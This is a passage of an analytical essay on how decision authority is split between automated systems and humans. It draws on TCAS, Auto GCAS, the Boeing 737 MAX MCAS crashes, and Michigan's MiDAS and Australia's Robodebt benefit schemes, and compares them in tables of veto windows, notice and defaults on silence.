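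Engineers also changed the software. The version on both aircraft at Überlingen could reverse its instructions, telling the climbing aircraft to descend and the descending one to climb. One condition was that the aircraft had to be more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. The Tupolev and the Boeing never met this condition because they descended almost together. EUROCONTROL found in simulations that a modification developed before the accident would have triggered a reversal, which would have separated the aircraft if the Boeing crew had followed it.

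A precedence rule can change much faster than the equipment on thousands of aircraft. A significant change to the reversal logic, called CP112E, was proposed in 2004 (MIT Lincoln Laboratory, 2018). In 2008 the industry published the standard for TCAS version 7.1, which improved reversals for aircraft that climb or descend together. ICAO's standard has excluded the older version only since January 2017, and some countries still allow it.

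Controllers still rely partly on the crew to learn of a TCAS instruction. The investigators recommended sending these instructions automatically to the controller's screen, but current guidance in IATA's *Performance assessment of pilot compliance to TCAS using FDM* tells pilots to notify the controller immediately if an instruction requires them to deviate from their clearance.

### When the autopilot flies the instruction

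A clear rule doesn't ensure that pilots carry it out correctly. A EUROCONTROL study from April 2021, which Airbus summarises in *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts*, found the following responses:

| Response | All instructions | "Climb" and "Descend" only |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 58.7% | 33.7% |
| Changed the flight path but missed the target | 29.8% | 44.2% |
| No response, or an excessive or opposite one | 11.5% | 22.1% |

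If two crews respond independently, both would fly a "Climb" and "Descend" pair correctly only about 11% of the time. Most such encounters don't end in a collision, because a weak response may still be enough and TCAS can issue an instruction for a stronger one. But the figures undermine the assumption that people reliably follow a single clear instruction. More than twenty years after Überlingen, EUROCONTROL still lists giving the controller priority over TCAS among the main reasons for wrong responses.

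Pilots originally had to disconnect the autopilot and fly avoidance manoeuvres by hand, using an indicator they rarely needed. They often overreacted, as FlightGlobal reported when Airbus introduced an alternative. Airbus connected TCAS to the autopilot. The "Traffic, traffic" warning arms a special mode, and the avoidance instruction activates it. The autopilot climbs or descends at the required rate, while the pilots monitor it and can take over at any time.

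If the pilot does nothing, an aircraft with manual TCAS continues on its path, while one with the Airbus function follows the instruction as long as the autopilot is on. The pilots have about 13 seconds between the warning and the instruction to decide whether to fly the manoeuvre themselves, and they can still take over once it has begun.

The autopilot's main advantage over a pilot is that it flies the required vertical rate consistently. It can be useful without reacting faster than a good pilot, and it may wait up to five seconds before the strongest of its standard manoeuvres, the same limit that pilots have. In a European trial, SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Link autopilot with ACAS (Airborne Collision Avoidance System)*, automatic responses began within four seconds.

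Airbus analysed more than 130,000 flights by its A350 and A380 aircraft and found that crews left the autopilot on in 91% of cases when TCAS issued an avoidance instruction. This is good evidence that these crews accept automatic execution. The analysis doesn't show how much safer automatic execution is, because it reports no comparison with similar aircraft flown by hand. In September 2021, automatic execution was active on only 33% of A330s and 31% of the A320 family.

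Automatic execution might not have saved the Tupolev either. Its crew switched off the autopilot's pitch control in the same second that TCAS announced "Climb", because they were obeying the controller. An Airbus crew who did the same would get guidance on their displays but would have to fly the climb themselves. Automatic execution helps when pilots are slow or imprecise, but a crew who have decided to follow the controller still need a rule about which instruction takes precedence.

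### The last moment in an F-16

Auto GCAS addresses a different kind of accident, in which a pilot flies an undamaged aircraft into the ground. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* lists this as the leading cause of death among F-16 pilots. Pilots may become disoriented or concentrate too hard on a target. Tight turns can also make them lose consciousness, and a rule that requires their approval does not work when they are unconscious.

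The system repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would take if it rolled its wings level and pulled up hard, and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. It starts the recovery when the predicted path comes too close to the ground. A simplified calculation for flat ground shows what determines this moment. The height lost during a recovery is roughly

vt sin γ + v²(1 − cos γ) / (g(n − 1)),

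where *v* is the aircraft's speed, *t* is the time it needs to roll level, *γ* is the angle of the dive, *g* is the acceleration of gravity and *n* is the force of the pull-up in multiples of *g*. The first term is the height lost while rolling, and the second is the height lost while the path curves upwards.

Suppose an aircraft diving at 250 metres per second takes one second to roll and then pulls up at 5 g. It loses about 340 metres (1,100 feet) of height recovering from a 30-degree dive and about 1,010 metres (3,300 feet) from a 60-degree dive. An alarm at a fixed height would therefore be too early for the shallower dive or too late for the steeper one. Two recoveries over the Nevada Test and Training Range began at about 2,600 and 4,000 feet above the ground, according to Popular Science. Both pilots had passed out, then came round during the pull-up and helped to recover the aircraft.

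Waiting also makes it easier to distinguish an emergency from a deliberate dive. Suppose the pilot in the 30-degree dive is attacking a ground target. At 1,000 metres, about five seconds remain, and the pilot may plan to pull up in three. An automatic recovery then would ruin the attack. By 340 metres, a pilot who intended to recover would almost certainly have started. In the cost model, waiting lowers *p*, the chance that the proposed action is wrong.

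The system can't wait until the calculated limit to start a recovery, because the map and the aircraft's measured position contain errors. Designers have to add a safety margin, and a larger margin causes more unwanted recoveries. Asking the pilot for approval would have the same drawback, because the system would have to ask several seconds earlier, when many dives are still intentional.

According to Defence Blog, the system runs in the background and needs no action from the pilot, who can override it. F-16 pilots know it is there, unlike the first Boeing 737 MAX pilots, whose manuals did not disclose a system that could push the nose down.

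The US Air Force began fitting Auto GCAS to F-16s in September 2014. The system saved its first pilot within weeks, during a steep strafing attack, "at the very last possible second", a programme manager told Air Force Magazine. In *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, the Air Force Research Laboratory, which developed the system, gives an official count of 12 pilots and 11 aircraft saved. Lockheed Martin counts 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. EurAsian Times' *F-22 'Disaster Averted'* reports that the system also saved three F-22s, including one whose pilot became disoriented over Alaska in June 2020.

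These counts are strong evidence that the system works, because an unconscious pilot in a dive has little chance of recovering unaided. AFRL's estimate that the system can prevent 98% of F-16 crashes of this kind is less certain, because it is the developer's forecast. The counts also leave out unwanted recoveries, so they can't be used to check how well waiting keeps the system from interrupting deliberate dives.

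### Why airline pilots kept the controls for longer

| Field | TCAS flown by hand | TCAS flown by autopilot | Auto GCAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | Climb or descend to avoid another aircraft | The same | Roll level and pull up to avoid the ground |
| Actor type | Machine proposes and chooses; human executes; TCAS outranks the controller | Machine proposes, chooses and executes; human may take over; TCAS outranks the controller | Machine proposes, chooses and executes; human may override |
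| Option set | One instruction, chosen by the machine | The same | One recovery manoeuvre, chosen by the machine |
| Veto window | None; the aircraft manoeuvres only if the pilot acts, but the rules allow few refusals | About 13 seconds before the manoeuvre, and throughout it | Mainly during the recovery |
| Notice | Crew: a warning, then an instruction. Controller: a radio report | The same, and the display shows that the autopilot mode is armed | The pilot knows the system is running and feels the pull-up |
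| Decision deadline | The last moment at which a climb or descent can still separate the aircraft | The same | The last moment at which a recovery can clear the ground |
| Default on silence | The aircraft stays on its path | The autopilot follows the instruction | The aircraft pulls up |

TCAS entered service in 1990, and airline pilots flew its instructions by hand for about two decades. Airbus was fitting the automatic function to all new A330s by April 2012, more than two years before Auto GCAS reached the F-16. Airlines had a workable alternative to automatic control for much longer, so they were not simply slower than the military to accept it. Flying by hand was workable because an airliner normally has two conscious pilots and TCAS gives them enough time to act. In the 1998 survey, airline pilots also strongly preferred approving actions to having the system take them automatically.

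False alarms were a further reason for caution. According to EUROCONTROL, prototypes from the late 1960s and early 1970s would have produced too many unnecessary alarms around busy airports. TCAS can't filter these out by waiting until the last second, because an airliner full of passengers has to manoeuvre gently and therefore early. It also has no information about when an aircraft is about to level off. If one is climbing towards its assigned altitude just below another aircraft, TCAS may predict a collision even though the pilots were going to level off in time. In the 2021 study, 65% of the instructions were to level off.

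Airbus has reduced unnecessary avoidance instructions by making the autopilot slow the aircraft's climb or descent after a "Traffic, traffic" warning near the assigned altitude. This often prevents the instruction, so automatic execution is less likely to cause a pointless manoeuvre.

A wrong manoeuvre also has different consequences. An unwanted pull-up in an F-16 may spoil an attack, while an unnecessary climb in crowded airspace can bring an airliner closer to a third aircraft and disrupt the controller's plan. Other aircraft are harder to predict than mapped terrain because they can turn or climb, and their pilots can ignore their own instructions. AFRL has also developed a combined system for fighters that avoids both the ground and other aircraft.

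## The Boeing 737 MAX and what pilots were told

The first Boeing 737 MAX aircraft had an undisclosed program called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). Pilots had switches that would stop it, but two crews lost control before they could use them effectively. Lion Air 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. All 346 people on the two flights died.

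### How MCAS moved the stabiliser

The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and Boeing's tests showed that the engines could tip the nose further up when it was already high. MCAS counteracted this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to lower the nose. It activated when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, was high, but only if the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted. If this angle is too high, the wing stalls and loses lift.

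The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one of them on each flight. If that sensor wrongly showed a high angle, MCAS pushed the nose down. Indonesia's final report on Lion Air 610, KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), explains that each activation could move the stabiliser nose-down by up to 2.5° at low speed, out of 4.2° available. Boeing originally set the limit at 0.6° but raised it because of flight tests in slow, nose-high conditions.

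A panel from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities later examined how the aircraft had been certified. According to its report, JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27° per second. The pilots' electric trim switches moved it at 0.2° per second with the flaps up. At these rates, a full activation took about nine seconds, and a pilot needed more than twelve to undo it.

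Pressing the trim switches stopped MCAS but also reset it. If the sensor still showed a high angle five seconds after the pilot let go, MCAS moved the stabiliser again. A faulty sensor could keep showing a high angle for the whole flight, so a pilot who only partly undid each movement left the aircraft trimmed further nose-down every time. If a pilot only tapped the switch after the first full movement, then by these figures the stabiliser could reach its limit little more than 20 seconds after MCAS first activated.

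### What a crew needed to know

In the terms of an allocation record, MCAS ran under a veto rule with no window before the action. The pilots could override it only once the stabiliser was moving. KNKT lists three responses that would have worked:

- Hold the trim switches long enough to undo the whole movement, every time.
- Set the two cutout switches to disconnect the electric trim, then move the stabiliser by turning a wheel by hand.
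- Leave the trim switches alone, so that MCAS does not reset, and hold the nose up with the control column.

Extending the flaps would also have stopped MCAS. To choose sensibly among these responses, a crew had to know that a system was moving the stabiliser, what switched it on, and that it would start again five seconds after each correction. They also needed to know to trim the nose back up before using the cutout switches, because the trim wheel becomes harder to turn the further the aircraft is out of trim and the faster it flies.

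The manuals and training didn't mention MCAS. Some of what pilots already knew was also misleading. On a 737, pulling back on the control column normally interrupts electric nose-down trim, but Boeing had designed the MAX so that this didn't work while MCAS was operating.

The aircraft also lacked an alert that might have pointed to the cause. Boeing had intended every MAX to display "AOA DISAGREE" when the two angle-of-attack sensors gave different readings. Because of a software error, the message worked only on aircraft with an optional indicator, which Lion Air's aircraft didn't have.

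### Three flights with a faulty sensor

A different Lion Air crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault the evening before the first crash. The table compares the three flights, using timings from KNKT and from *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB).

| | Lion Air 43 | Lion Air 610 | Ethiopian Airlines 302 |
|---|---|---|---|
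| Difference between the sensors | About 21° | About 21° | About 59° |
| First MCAS movement | 10 seconds | 10 seconds | 9 seconds |
| Cutout switches | Used after 3 minutes 40 seconds and 12 activations | Never used | Used after the second activation, then apparently switched back |
| Time available | Enough to find the solution | 9 minutes 21 seconds from the first activation to the end of the recording | A six-minute flight, with less than 30 seconds left at the last activation |
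| Outcome | Landed in Jakarta | 189 people died | 157 people died |

The captain of Lion Air 43 knew that engineers had just replaced the left sensor, and KNKT thinks this helped him identify the problem. He set the switches to cutout, briefly switched them back, saw the problem return, and set them to cutout again. But he didn't record in the maintenance log that the stall warning had run throughout the flight or that he had used the cutout switches, so the next crew had no notice of his solution.

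On Lion Air 610, the stall warning began shaking the captain's control column at take-off, and the crew saw messages that their airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The captain asked for the emergency steps for unreliable airspeed, and the first officer took more than three and a half minutes to find the checklist.

The crew retracted the flaps, and MCAS activated for the first time. Eight seconds later, the captain ordered the flaps out again, which kept MCAS off for almost three minutes. The flaps then went back up with no discussion on the cockpit recording, and MCAS started again. A crew who knew that MCAS worked only with the flaps up would have had a strong reason to leave them out.

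For more than five minutes the captain kept control by trimming the nose back up after each MCAS activation. He then handed over to the first officer without mentioning the trimming. In the last minute, MCAS ran for about 24 seconds and the first officer trimmed against it for only about ten. He pulled on the column with up to 103 pounds of force, well over the 75 pounds that certification rules allow, but couldn't stop the descent.

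The Ethiopian crew had more information than the crew in the first crash, because the FAA had since ordered an addition to the flight manual. It described the effects of a faulty sensor, with instructions to turn off the electric trim using the cutout switches and leave it off. The captain only partly undid the first MCAS movement. He undid the second, but the crew then cut off the electric trim while the aircraft was still out of balance, so they had to keep pulling on the column to stay level.

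The engines also stayed at take-off thrust, according to SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*. AirlineRatings' *NTSB says MAX certification underestimated pilot experience* reports that the crew turned the system back on because the aircraft was flying too fast for them to trim it by hand. About 32 seconds before impact, the flight recorder logged two brief electric trim inputs, which would have been impossible with the switches still in cutout. MCAS activated again five seconds later.

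This crew knew which switches to use but still lost control, so telling pilots about a procedure was not enough. JATR members recommended that the FAA check whether the manual put enough emphasis on trimming the aircraft electrically before using the cutout switches.

### The four-second assumption

FAA guidance tells test pilots to wait before responding to a malfunction, to allow for the time an ordinary pilot would need. Test pilots often assume one second to recognise the problem and three to react. JATR found that manufacturers seemed to turn these figures into a design assumption that any pilot would respond correctly within four seconds. In that time MCAS would move the stabiliser only a little over 1°, which Boeing assumed a pilot could easily overcome.

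JATR found no studies that supported the figures. It traced the three-second reaction time to guidance written decades ago, when crews watched their autopilots constantly. A NASA study of airline pilots had found much longer reaction times, even when the pilots were expecting the problem.

The captain of Lion Air flight 610 pulled on the column less than two seconds after MCAS first activated, and the captain of the previous flight did so within two or three. But both were reacting to the force on the column and didn't yet know its cause. The earlier crew needed 220 seconds to find a lasting solution. The certification assumption was four seconds, which gave pilots time to notice the problem and act but almost no time to understand it.

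Boeing's optimistic assumption about pilots also helped justify a design that demanded more of them. Because Boeing expected pilots to counter an unwanted activation promptly, it classified the hazard as "major" in normal flight, the second-lowest of four categories. KNKT explains that a major failure may occur up to once in 100,000 flight hours, while the next category, "hazardous", allows only one in 10 million and generally requires two sensors. The lower rating also meant that Boeing did not have to do a more detailed failure analysis, which could have shown how much depended on one sensor.

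In the tests behind this classification, Boeing moved the stabiliser in a simulator and watched how pilots responded. It did not simulate a faulty sensor, so the test pilots had no shaking control column or messages about airspeed and altitude. The NTSB's main criticism in 2019 was that Boeing had not considered, in these tests or in its safety assessment, how several simultaneous alerts might affect pilots' ability to choose the right procedure. The NTSB recommended that the FAA require Boeing and other manufacturers to account for such combinations.

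Boeing's engineers and test pilots had discussed repeated MCAS activations, but judged them no worse than a single one because they assumed that pilots would fully correct the trim each time. The reports disagree about a further test. According to the NTSB, pilots reassessed the hazard in a simulator after Boeing decided to increase the stabiliser's movement, but KNKT concluded that no simulator test had let the stabiliser move the full 2.5°.

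### Boeing's case for leaving MCAS out of the manual

Boeing first proposed removing MCAS from the pilots' manual in March 2016, the same month it decided to raise the system's limit from 0.6° to 2.5°. It argued that MCAS worked automatically in the background, that crews were unlikely to encounter it in normal flight, and that the response to a failure was the same as on earlier 737s. Pilots already had an emergency procedure for a "runaway stabiliser", which ended with using the cutout switches. The certification rules also prohibit manuals from including procedures that are unrelated to airworthiness or outside the crew's control. The FAA accepted the proposal.

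Lion Air 43 gives this argument some support, because its crew saved the aircraft with the existing procedure even though they had never heard of MCAS. A pilot may not need to know why the stabiliser is moving in order to switch it off. Leaving out unnecessary detail can also make a manual easier to use in an emergency.

According to KNKT, an MCAS failure didn't look like the runaway stabiliser that pilots had learned to recognise. A runaway stabiliser keeps moving, while MCAS stopped whenever the pilot trimmed, then started again five seconds later. The noise of the shaking control column may have masked the sound of the trim wheels turning, and the most prominent messages pointed to the checklist for unreliable airspeed. Pilots moving from older 737s to the MAX also received no refresher on the runaway procedure.

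KNKT's argument is stronger, because an emergency procedure is useful only if the crew can tell that they need it. The Lion Air 43 crew worked this out only after MCAS had activated twelve times, even though they had been told about the new sensor. The omission also affected the regulator. According to JATR, the FAA board that set training requirements did not fully know what MCAS did, so it couldn't properly judge what pilots needed to learn.

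Investigators still disagree about how much responsibility the Ethiopian crew had. Ethiopia's final report, EAIB's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report B737* (2022), named repeated MCAS inputs as the most probable cause and called the system's activation "unrecoverable", according to AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*. After Ethiopia left the NTSB's comments out of the report, the agency took the unusual step of publishing them itself (NTSB, 2022). NTSB (2023) disputed several findings and repeated that the investigation had paid too little attention to human performance. France's investigators listed "inappropriate actions" by the crew alongside MCAS in BEA's *Accident du Boeing 737 immatriculé ET-AVJ et exploité par Ethiopian Airlines*.

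According to AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* (2023), neither the US nor the French investigators deny Boeing's role. The two explanations are compatible. Lower thrust would probably have made the trim wheel easier to turn, but the crew needed the wheel only because MCAS had put the aircraft out of trim.

### The redesign

Boeing changed both the software and what it told pilots. The new version compares the two sensors, and an FAA official told Congress in 2019 that MCAS cannot operate if they differ by 5.5° or more, according to Air101 (2019). In a statement on the Lion Air report, Boeing said that MCAS now activates only once in response to a false reading and is limited so that pilots can always overcome it with the control column. Boeing also said it had updated its manuals and training.

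| Field | Original MCAS | Redesigned MCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Actor type | The machine chooses and executes, using one sensor; pilots may override | The same, but two sensors must agree |
| Option set | One action: move the stabiliser nose-down, by up to 2.5° each time | The same action, within a limit that the control column can overcome |
| Veto window | None beforehand; pilots can override the movement, but MCAS may act again after five seconds | None beforehand; pilots can override the movement, and MCAS does not repeat it |
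| Notice | No mention in manuals or training; no sensor alert on some aircraft | Updated manuals and training |
| Decision deadline | The point at which pilots can no longer hold the nose up, which incomplete corrections bring closer | MCAS alone should no longer create such a point |
| Default on silence | MCAS moves the stabiliser, even if the sensors disagree | If the sensors disagree, MCAS does nothing |

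The sensor comparison alone would probably have prevented both crashes, since the readings differed by about 21° in one and 59° in the other. It is more dependable than giving pilots better notice because it requires no action from them. Keeping MCAS inactive when the readings disagree also seems to carry little risk. Boeing flew tight turns without the system that includes MCAS and found nothing unsafe up to about twice the force of gravity, although JATR members still wanted the FAA to review how the aircraft stalls without that system.

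Pilots still need to be told about failures that the sensor comparison doesn't catch, such as two sensors giving the same wrong reading. MCAS could then activate once, and the pilots would have to recognise it. Even when MCAS stays off, a single bad sensor can make the control column shake and the airspeed readings conflict. The NTSB therefore recommended that the FAA develop standards for cockpit tools that help pilots see which problem to deal with first, and then require airliners to have them.

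## Automated benefit decisions in Michigan and Australia

The 737 MAX crews had minutes at most to override a system that their manuals had left out or barely explained. Benefit agencies give people days or weeks to object to an automated decision, but the people who have to object are untrained and have their own money at stake. Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used a system called MiDAS to accuse tens of thousands of people of fraud. From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government's Robodebt scheme billed hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients for supposed overpayments. In both systems, the decision went ahead if the person didn't reply.

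### From a flag to a seized tax refund

MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, opened to claimants in October 2013. A 2020 opinion of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan describes how it could take a fraud case from start to finish:

1. The software flags a claim, for instance because an employer has reported wages for weeks in which the claimant drew benefits.
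2. It generates a questionnaire for the claimant.
3. It decides whether there was fraud by following logic trees, which are fixed sequences of if-then rules.
4. It issues a notice of the finding.
5. It collects the money by intercepting tax refunds or taking part of the person's wages.

A member of staff could perform any of these steps except the second.

Under Michigan law, fraud requires both an overpayment and intent, as Justia's *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* explains. A mismatch between two records can suggest an overpayment but is little evidence of intent, so the agency relied on the questionnaire to establish intent. According to the federal appeals court's 2023 opinion in FindLaw's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, failing to return the questionnaire or choosing certain multiple-choice answers led to a finding of fraud.

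According to lawyers in an earlier lawsuit, Zynda v. Zimmer, the questionnaire asked claimants whether they had intentionally given false information, and then why they had believed they were entitled to benefits. The listed reasons included needing the money and not understanding how to report earnings. Claimants could add a statement, but the questionnaire didn't state what they had supposedly done wrong, so they had to guess what to explain.

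### One bonus, thirteen weeks of wages

Grant Bauserman lost his job at the manufacturer Eaton Aeroquip in September 2013 and drew benefits of $362 a week until March 2014. On 31 March, according to his complaint, Eaton paid him a bonus for work he had done before he left.

The agency's letters to him, reproduced in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Appellant's Appendix, Volume One* (2021), list earnings of $2,843 in each of the first thirteen weeks of 2014. The weekly amounts differ by no more than a cent. A person or a program appears to have divided a single payment of about $37,000 by thirteen. Each week's share was far above the limit for receiving benefits. If the agency had counted the bonus in the week it arrived, the bonus would not have affected his benefits, because they had already ended.

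The table combines the agency's letters with Bauserman's complaint and the account in the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022).

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 October 2014 | The agency sends a questionnaire to his online benefits account; claimants have ten days to reply |
| Late November | He logs in and finds it |
| 1 December | He replies that Eaton paid him no wages for 2014 |
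| 3 December | The agency finds him ineligible for eleven weeks of benefits and finds that he intentionally misled it; he has 30 days to appeal |
| 13 January 2015 | A monthly statement describes the finding as unappealed and final |
| 20 January | The agency gives him 60 days to pay or contest the debt before it takes his federal tax refund; he writes again and encloses a letter from Eaton |
| 17 March | He writes a third time and encloses the pay stub for the bonus |
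| June | The agency intercepts his tax refund |
| 9 September | He sues |
| 30 September | The agency declares its findings null and void, and later returns his money |

The agency demanded the eleven weeks of benefits, $3,982, plus a penalty of four times that amount, for a total of $19,910.

Bauserman had no reason to check his online account in October, since his benefits had ended seven months earlier and he had moved to another state for a new job. He alleges in his complaint that he received no letter or email telling him a message was waiting. He had given the agency his email address when he applied. The application screens included a warning that claimants might have to return a form within ten days, but few people would remember it a year later.

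Accounts differ on what happened after 3 December. Bauserman's complaint alleges that the agency never notified him of a fraud finding. According to the court, he protested in time through the agency's website, and the state's hearing office received the protest and sent it back to the agency. If the court is right, he used his veto within the window and still lost his tax refund. The January statement listed no appeal, which suggests that the collection process never registered his objection.

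Teddy Broe, who sued with him, missed the deadline to appeal. The agency ruled against him in July 2014 and sent its messages to an online account he had stopped using. He had received about $2,200 in benefits, and the agency billed him for more than $8,000. He wrote to explain in April 2015, but the agency took his tax refunds in May and at first rejected his appeal as late. In November it reversed the finding and then repaid him.

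Other claimants may have seen their notices. The four remaining plaintiffs in the Cahoo lawsuit said they had not seen or received them, but the agency's logs showed activity on their accounts around the relevant times. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2022) notes that somebody checked Patti Jo Cahoo's account 22 times between the first questionnaire and the fraud findings. The judge thought the plaintiffs might have read the notices and forgotten them. He had already criticised the questionnaires for not specifying the alleged wrongdoing, and a vague message is easy to ignore or forget.

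### How many findings were wrong

The agency switched off automatic fraud findings in August 2015 and began reviewing old cases. Its final figures, from August 2017, separate the findings that MiDAS had made alone from those in which staff had taken some part:

| Type of finding | Cases reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Made by MiDAS alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Made with some staff involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

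The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's earlier progress report, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), gives a lower rate. The agency was reviewing about 28,000 fraud cases dating from 2013 to 2015 and had reversed about 47.5% of those it had reviewed in 2017. The report doesn't separate automated findings from the rest, so this figure isn't an error rate for the software.

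The gap between 85% and 44% suggests that staff prevented some errors, but it doesn't show how many. The agency didn't assign cases to staff at random, and people who answered the questionnaire may have been more likely to get a human decision. "Some staff involvement" could also mean that an employee performed only one of the five steps. In the Cahoo case, the companies that had worked on MiDAS argued that the software had not decided the plaintiffs' claims entirely on its own. Some people whose fraud findings the agency reversed may still have received too much money, since an honest mistake can also cause an overpayment.

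An error rate of 44% is still very high for an accusation of fraud. Human involvement does little good if the employee works from the same mismatched records and treats silence as guilt. One of the contractors, FAST Enterprises, argued that the agency had found fraud from unanswered questionnaires before FAST was involved. That argument served the company's defence, but the harsh penalties certainly came before the software, which let the agency apply harsh rules to many more people. Karl Williams, another plaintiff in Bauserman's lawsuit, received a demand for $9,875 plus a $39,500 penalty in June 2012, sixteen months before MiDAS opened.

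### What the courts and the legislature did

In July 2022, the Michigan Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that people could sue the state for damages for violating their right to due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. At that stage the court had to assume the plaintiffs' allegations were true, so it didn't decide whether the agency had violated that right. The ruling opened the way for about 40,000 workers to sue, according to Bloomberg Law's *Workers Can Sue Michigan Over Bogus Unemployment Fraud Findings* (2022). In October, the state agreed to a $20 million settlement, which would have been $500 each if divided equally among those workers.

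In the federal case, by contrast, the Cahoo plaintiffs lost their claim against the two agency supervisors they had sued. The appeals court had let the claim proceed in 2019 because the plaintiffs alleged that MiDAS cut off benefits at once, without notice or a hearing. By 2023, the evidence showed that the four plaintiffs had already stopped receiving benefits. They had 30 days to protest, followed by several levels of appeal, and the state took their money only months or years later. The court held that no clearly established law prohibited this procedure, so the supervisors were immune. It didn't decide whether the questionnaires and notices were constitutional.

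The ruling shows how much a window can matter legally even if few people manage to use it. The judges gave weight to the existence of the 30-day window and the appeals, while the agency's own review measured how often the findings were wrong.

Other reforms went further than the courts required. In October 2015, the US Department of Labor told states not to let automated systems make findings of overpayment or fraud without input from staff. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) reports that the state auditor also wanted the agency to tell people more clearly why it was accusing them. Michigan's legislature then prohibited fraud findings based solely on a computer match, and in 2017 it reduced the penalties.

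### How Robodebt turned annual income into a debt

Australia's welfare agency, Centrelink, pays unemployment benefits by the fortnight, and the amount depends on what the person earned in that fortnight. Robodebt compared the income recipients had reported to Centrelink with the annual figures employers had given the tax office. If the tax office's figure for a recipient was higher, the system sent her a request to explain the difference. If she didn't provide fortnightly figures, it spread the tax office's total evenly over the period of employment.

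Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of a year and nothing in the second half, and claims benefits only while she is out of work. A year has 26 fortnights.

| | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged earnings per fortnight | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefits | None | Full rate |

She has reported her income correctly and owes nothing. After averaging, she appears to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight for which she reported no income to Centrelink.

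The income test turns this into a debt. Under the rules for a single person in 2016, the first A$104 of fortnightly earnings didn't affect the benefit. Each dollar between A$104 and A$254 reduced it by 50 cents, and each dollar above A$254 by 60 cents. Earnings of A$1,000 would therefore reduce the benefit by 0.5 × 150 + 0.6 × 746 = A$522.60, leaving her about A$5 of a full payment of roughly A$528. Over thirteen fortnights, the false debt comes to A$6,793.80. The system sometimes added a 10% recovery fee, which would bring the debt to almost A$7,500.

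Averaging is accurate for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. It would also have been accurate in this example if the employer had told the tax office that the job lasted only six months, because the system would have spread the income over only those months. But some employers reported the whole financial year, and even with accurate dates, averaging is inaccurate for casual workers whose hours change from one fortnight to the next. People who move in and out of work are especially likely to need unemployment benefits, so the method was least accurate for many of the people it targeted.

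Bauserman's debt came from much the same error as in Australia, over a shorter period. Michigan treated one payment as wages earned over thirteen weeks, and Australia treated half a year's wages as if they had been earned over a full year.

### The burden of proof

Before Robodebt, a compliance officer who noticed a mismatch normally investigated it and could require an employer to hand over payroll records. Under Robodebt, the recipient had to enter her earnings for each fortnight and support them with payslips or bank statements, sometimes for work done five years earlier. She initially had 21 days to respond. If she couldn't disprove the averaged figure, Centrelink treated the mismatch as proof of a debt, even though it only showed that something needed checking.

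This shift also affected people who answered. Someone might reply on the first day and still lose because her old employer had closed and she could not get evidence from it. An allocation of decision rights therefore has to specify who must produce evidence and what happens if nobody can. The entry that sets the default for silence can cover this if it also applies to replies without proof.

The early letters made the task harder. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the Australian government, found in 2017 that they didn't clearly explain that the system would average a person's income and left out the compliance team's telephone number. Some letters never reached the recipient. Deanna Amato's went to an old address, so she learned of her debt when the government took her tax refund. When officials later obtained her payroll records, her debt fell to almost nothing.

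In November 2019, a few days after it stopped relying on averaging alone, the government conceded in Amato's Federal Court lawsuit that averaged income couldn't establish that she owed the debt. Members of an appeals tribunal had been reaching the same conclusion since 2017, but the government neither appealed against those decisions nor changed the scheme. A win at the tribunal cancelled only that recipient's debt, and everyone who hadn't appealed still had to pay.

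### The Royal Commission and compensation

A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported in July 2023 that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Officials at the social services department had received legal advice in 2014 that averaging would probably not comply with the law, but the proposal to the Cabinet didn't say the law would have to change. The Commission also heard from the families of people who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices. It made 57 recommendations, and the government accepted nearly all of them, at least in principle.

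Compensation took longer than the refunds. In 2021, the Federal Court approved a settlement that included A$112 million in compensation. The judge found that the government had claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people without a legal basis and had collected about A$751 million of it. After the Royal Commission revealed what officials had known, the claimants reopened the case. In September 2025, the government agreed to pay another A$475 million, subject to the court's approval.

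Australia has also improved the data behind its decisions. Employers now report wages to the tax office every payday, and since December 2020 Centrelink has been able to use those reports to fill in recipients' income. This makes averaging unnecessary for recent work if employers report accurately.

### The two allocation records

| Field | MiDAS | Robodebt |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Find fraud, demand repayment and add a penalty | Raise and recover a debt |
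| Actor type | Machine proposes, chooses and executes, sometimes with staff involvement; the claimant may object | Machine proposes and calculates; the recipient may supply other figures; officials and debt collectors help to recover the money |
| Option set | Multiple-choice answers, with room for a statement | Accept the tax office's figure or enter earnings for each fortnight |
| Veto window | Ten days for the questionnaire, then 30 days to protest | At first 21 days, followed by rights to review and appeal |
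| Notice | Often only a message in an online account; the questionnaire doesn't explain the suspicion | A letter or online message that doesn't clearly explain averaging |
| Decision deadline | Nothing outside the agency requires a decision within days | The same |
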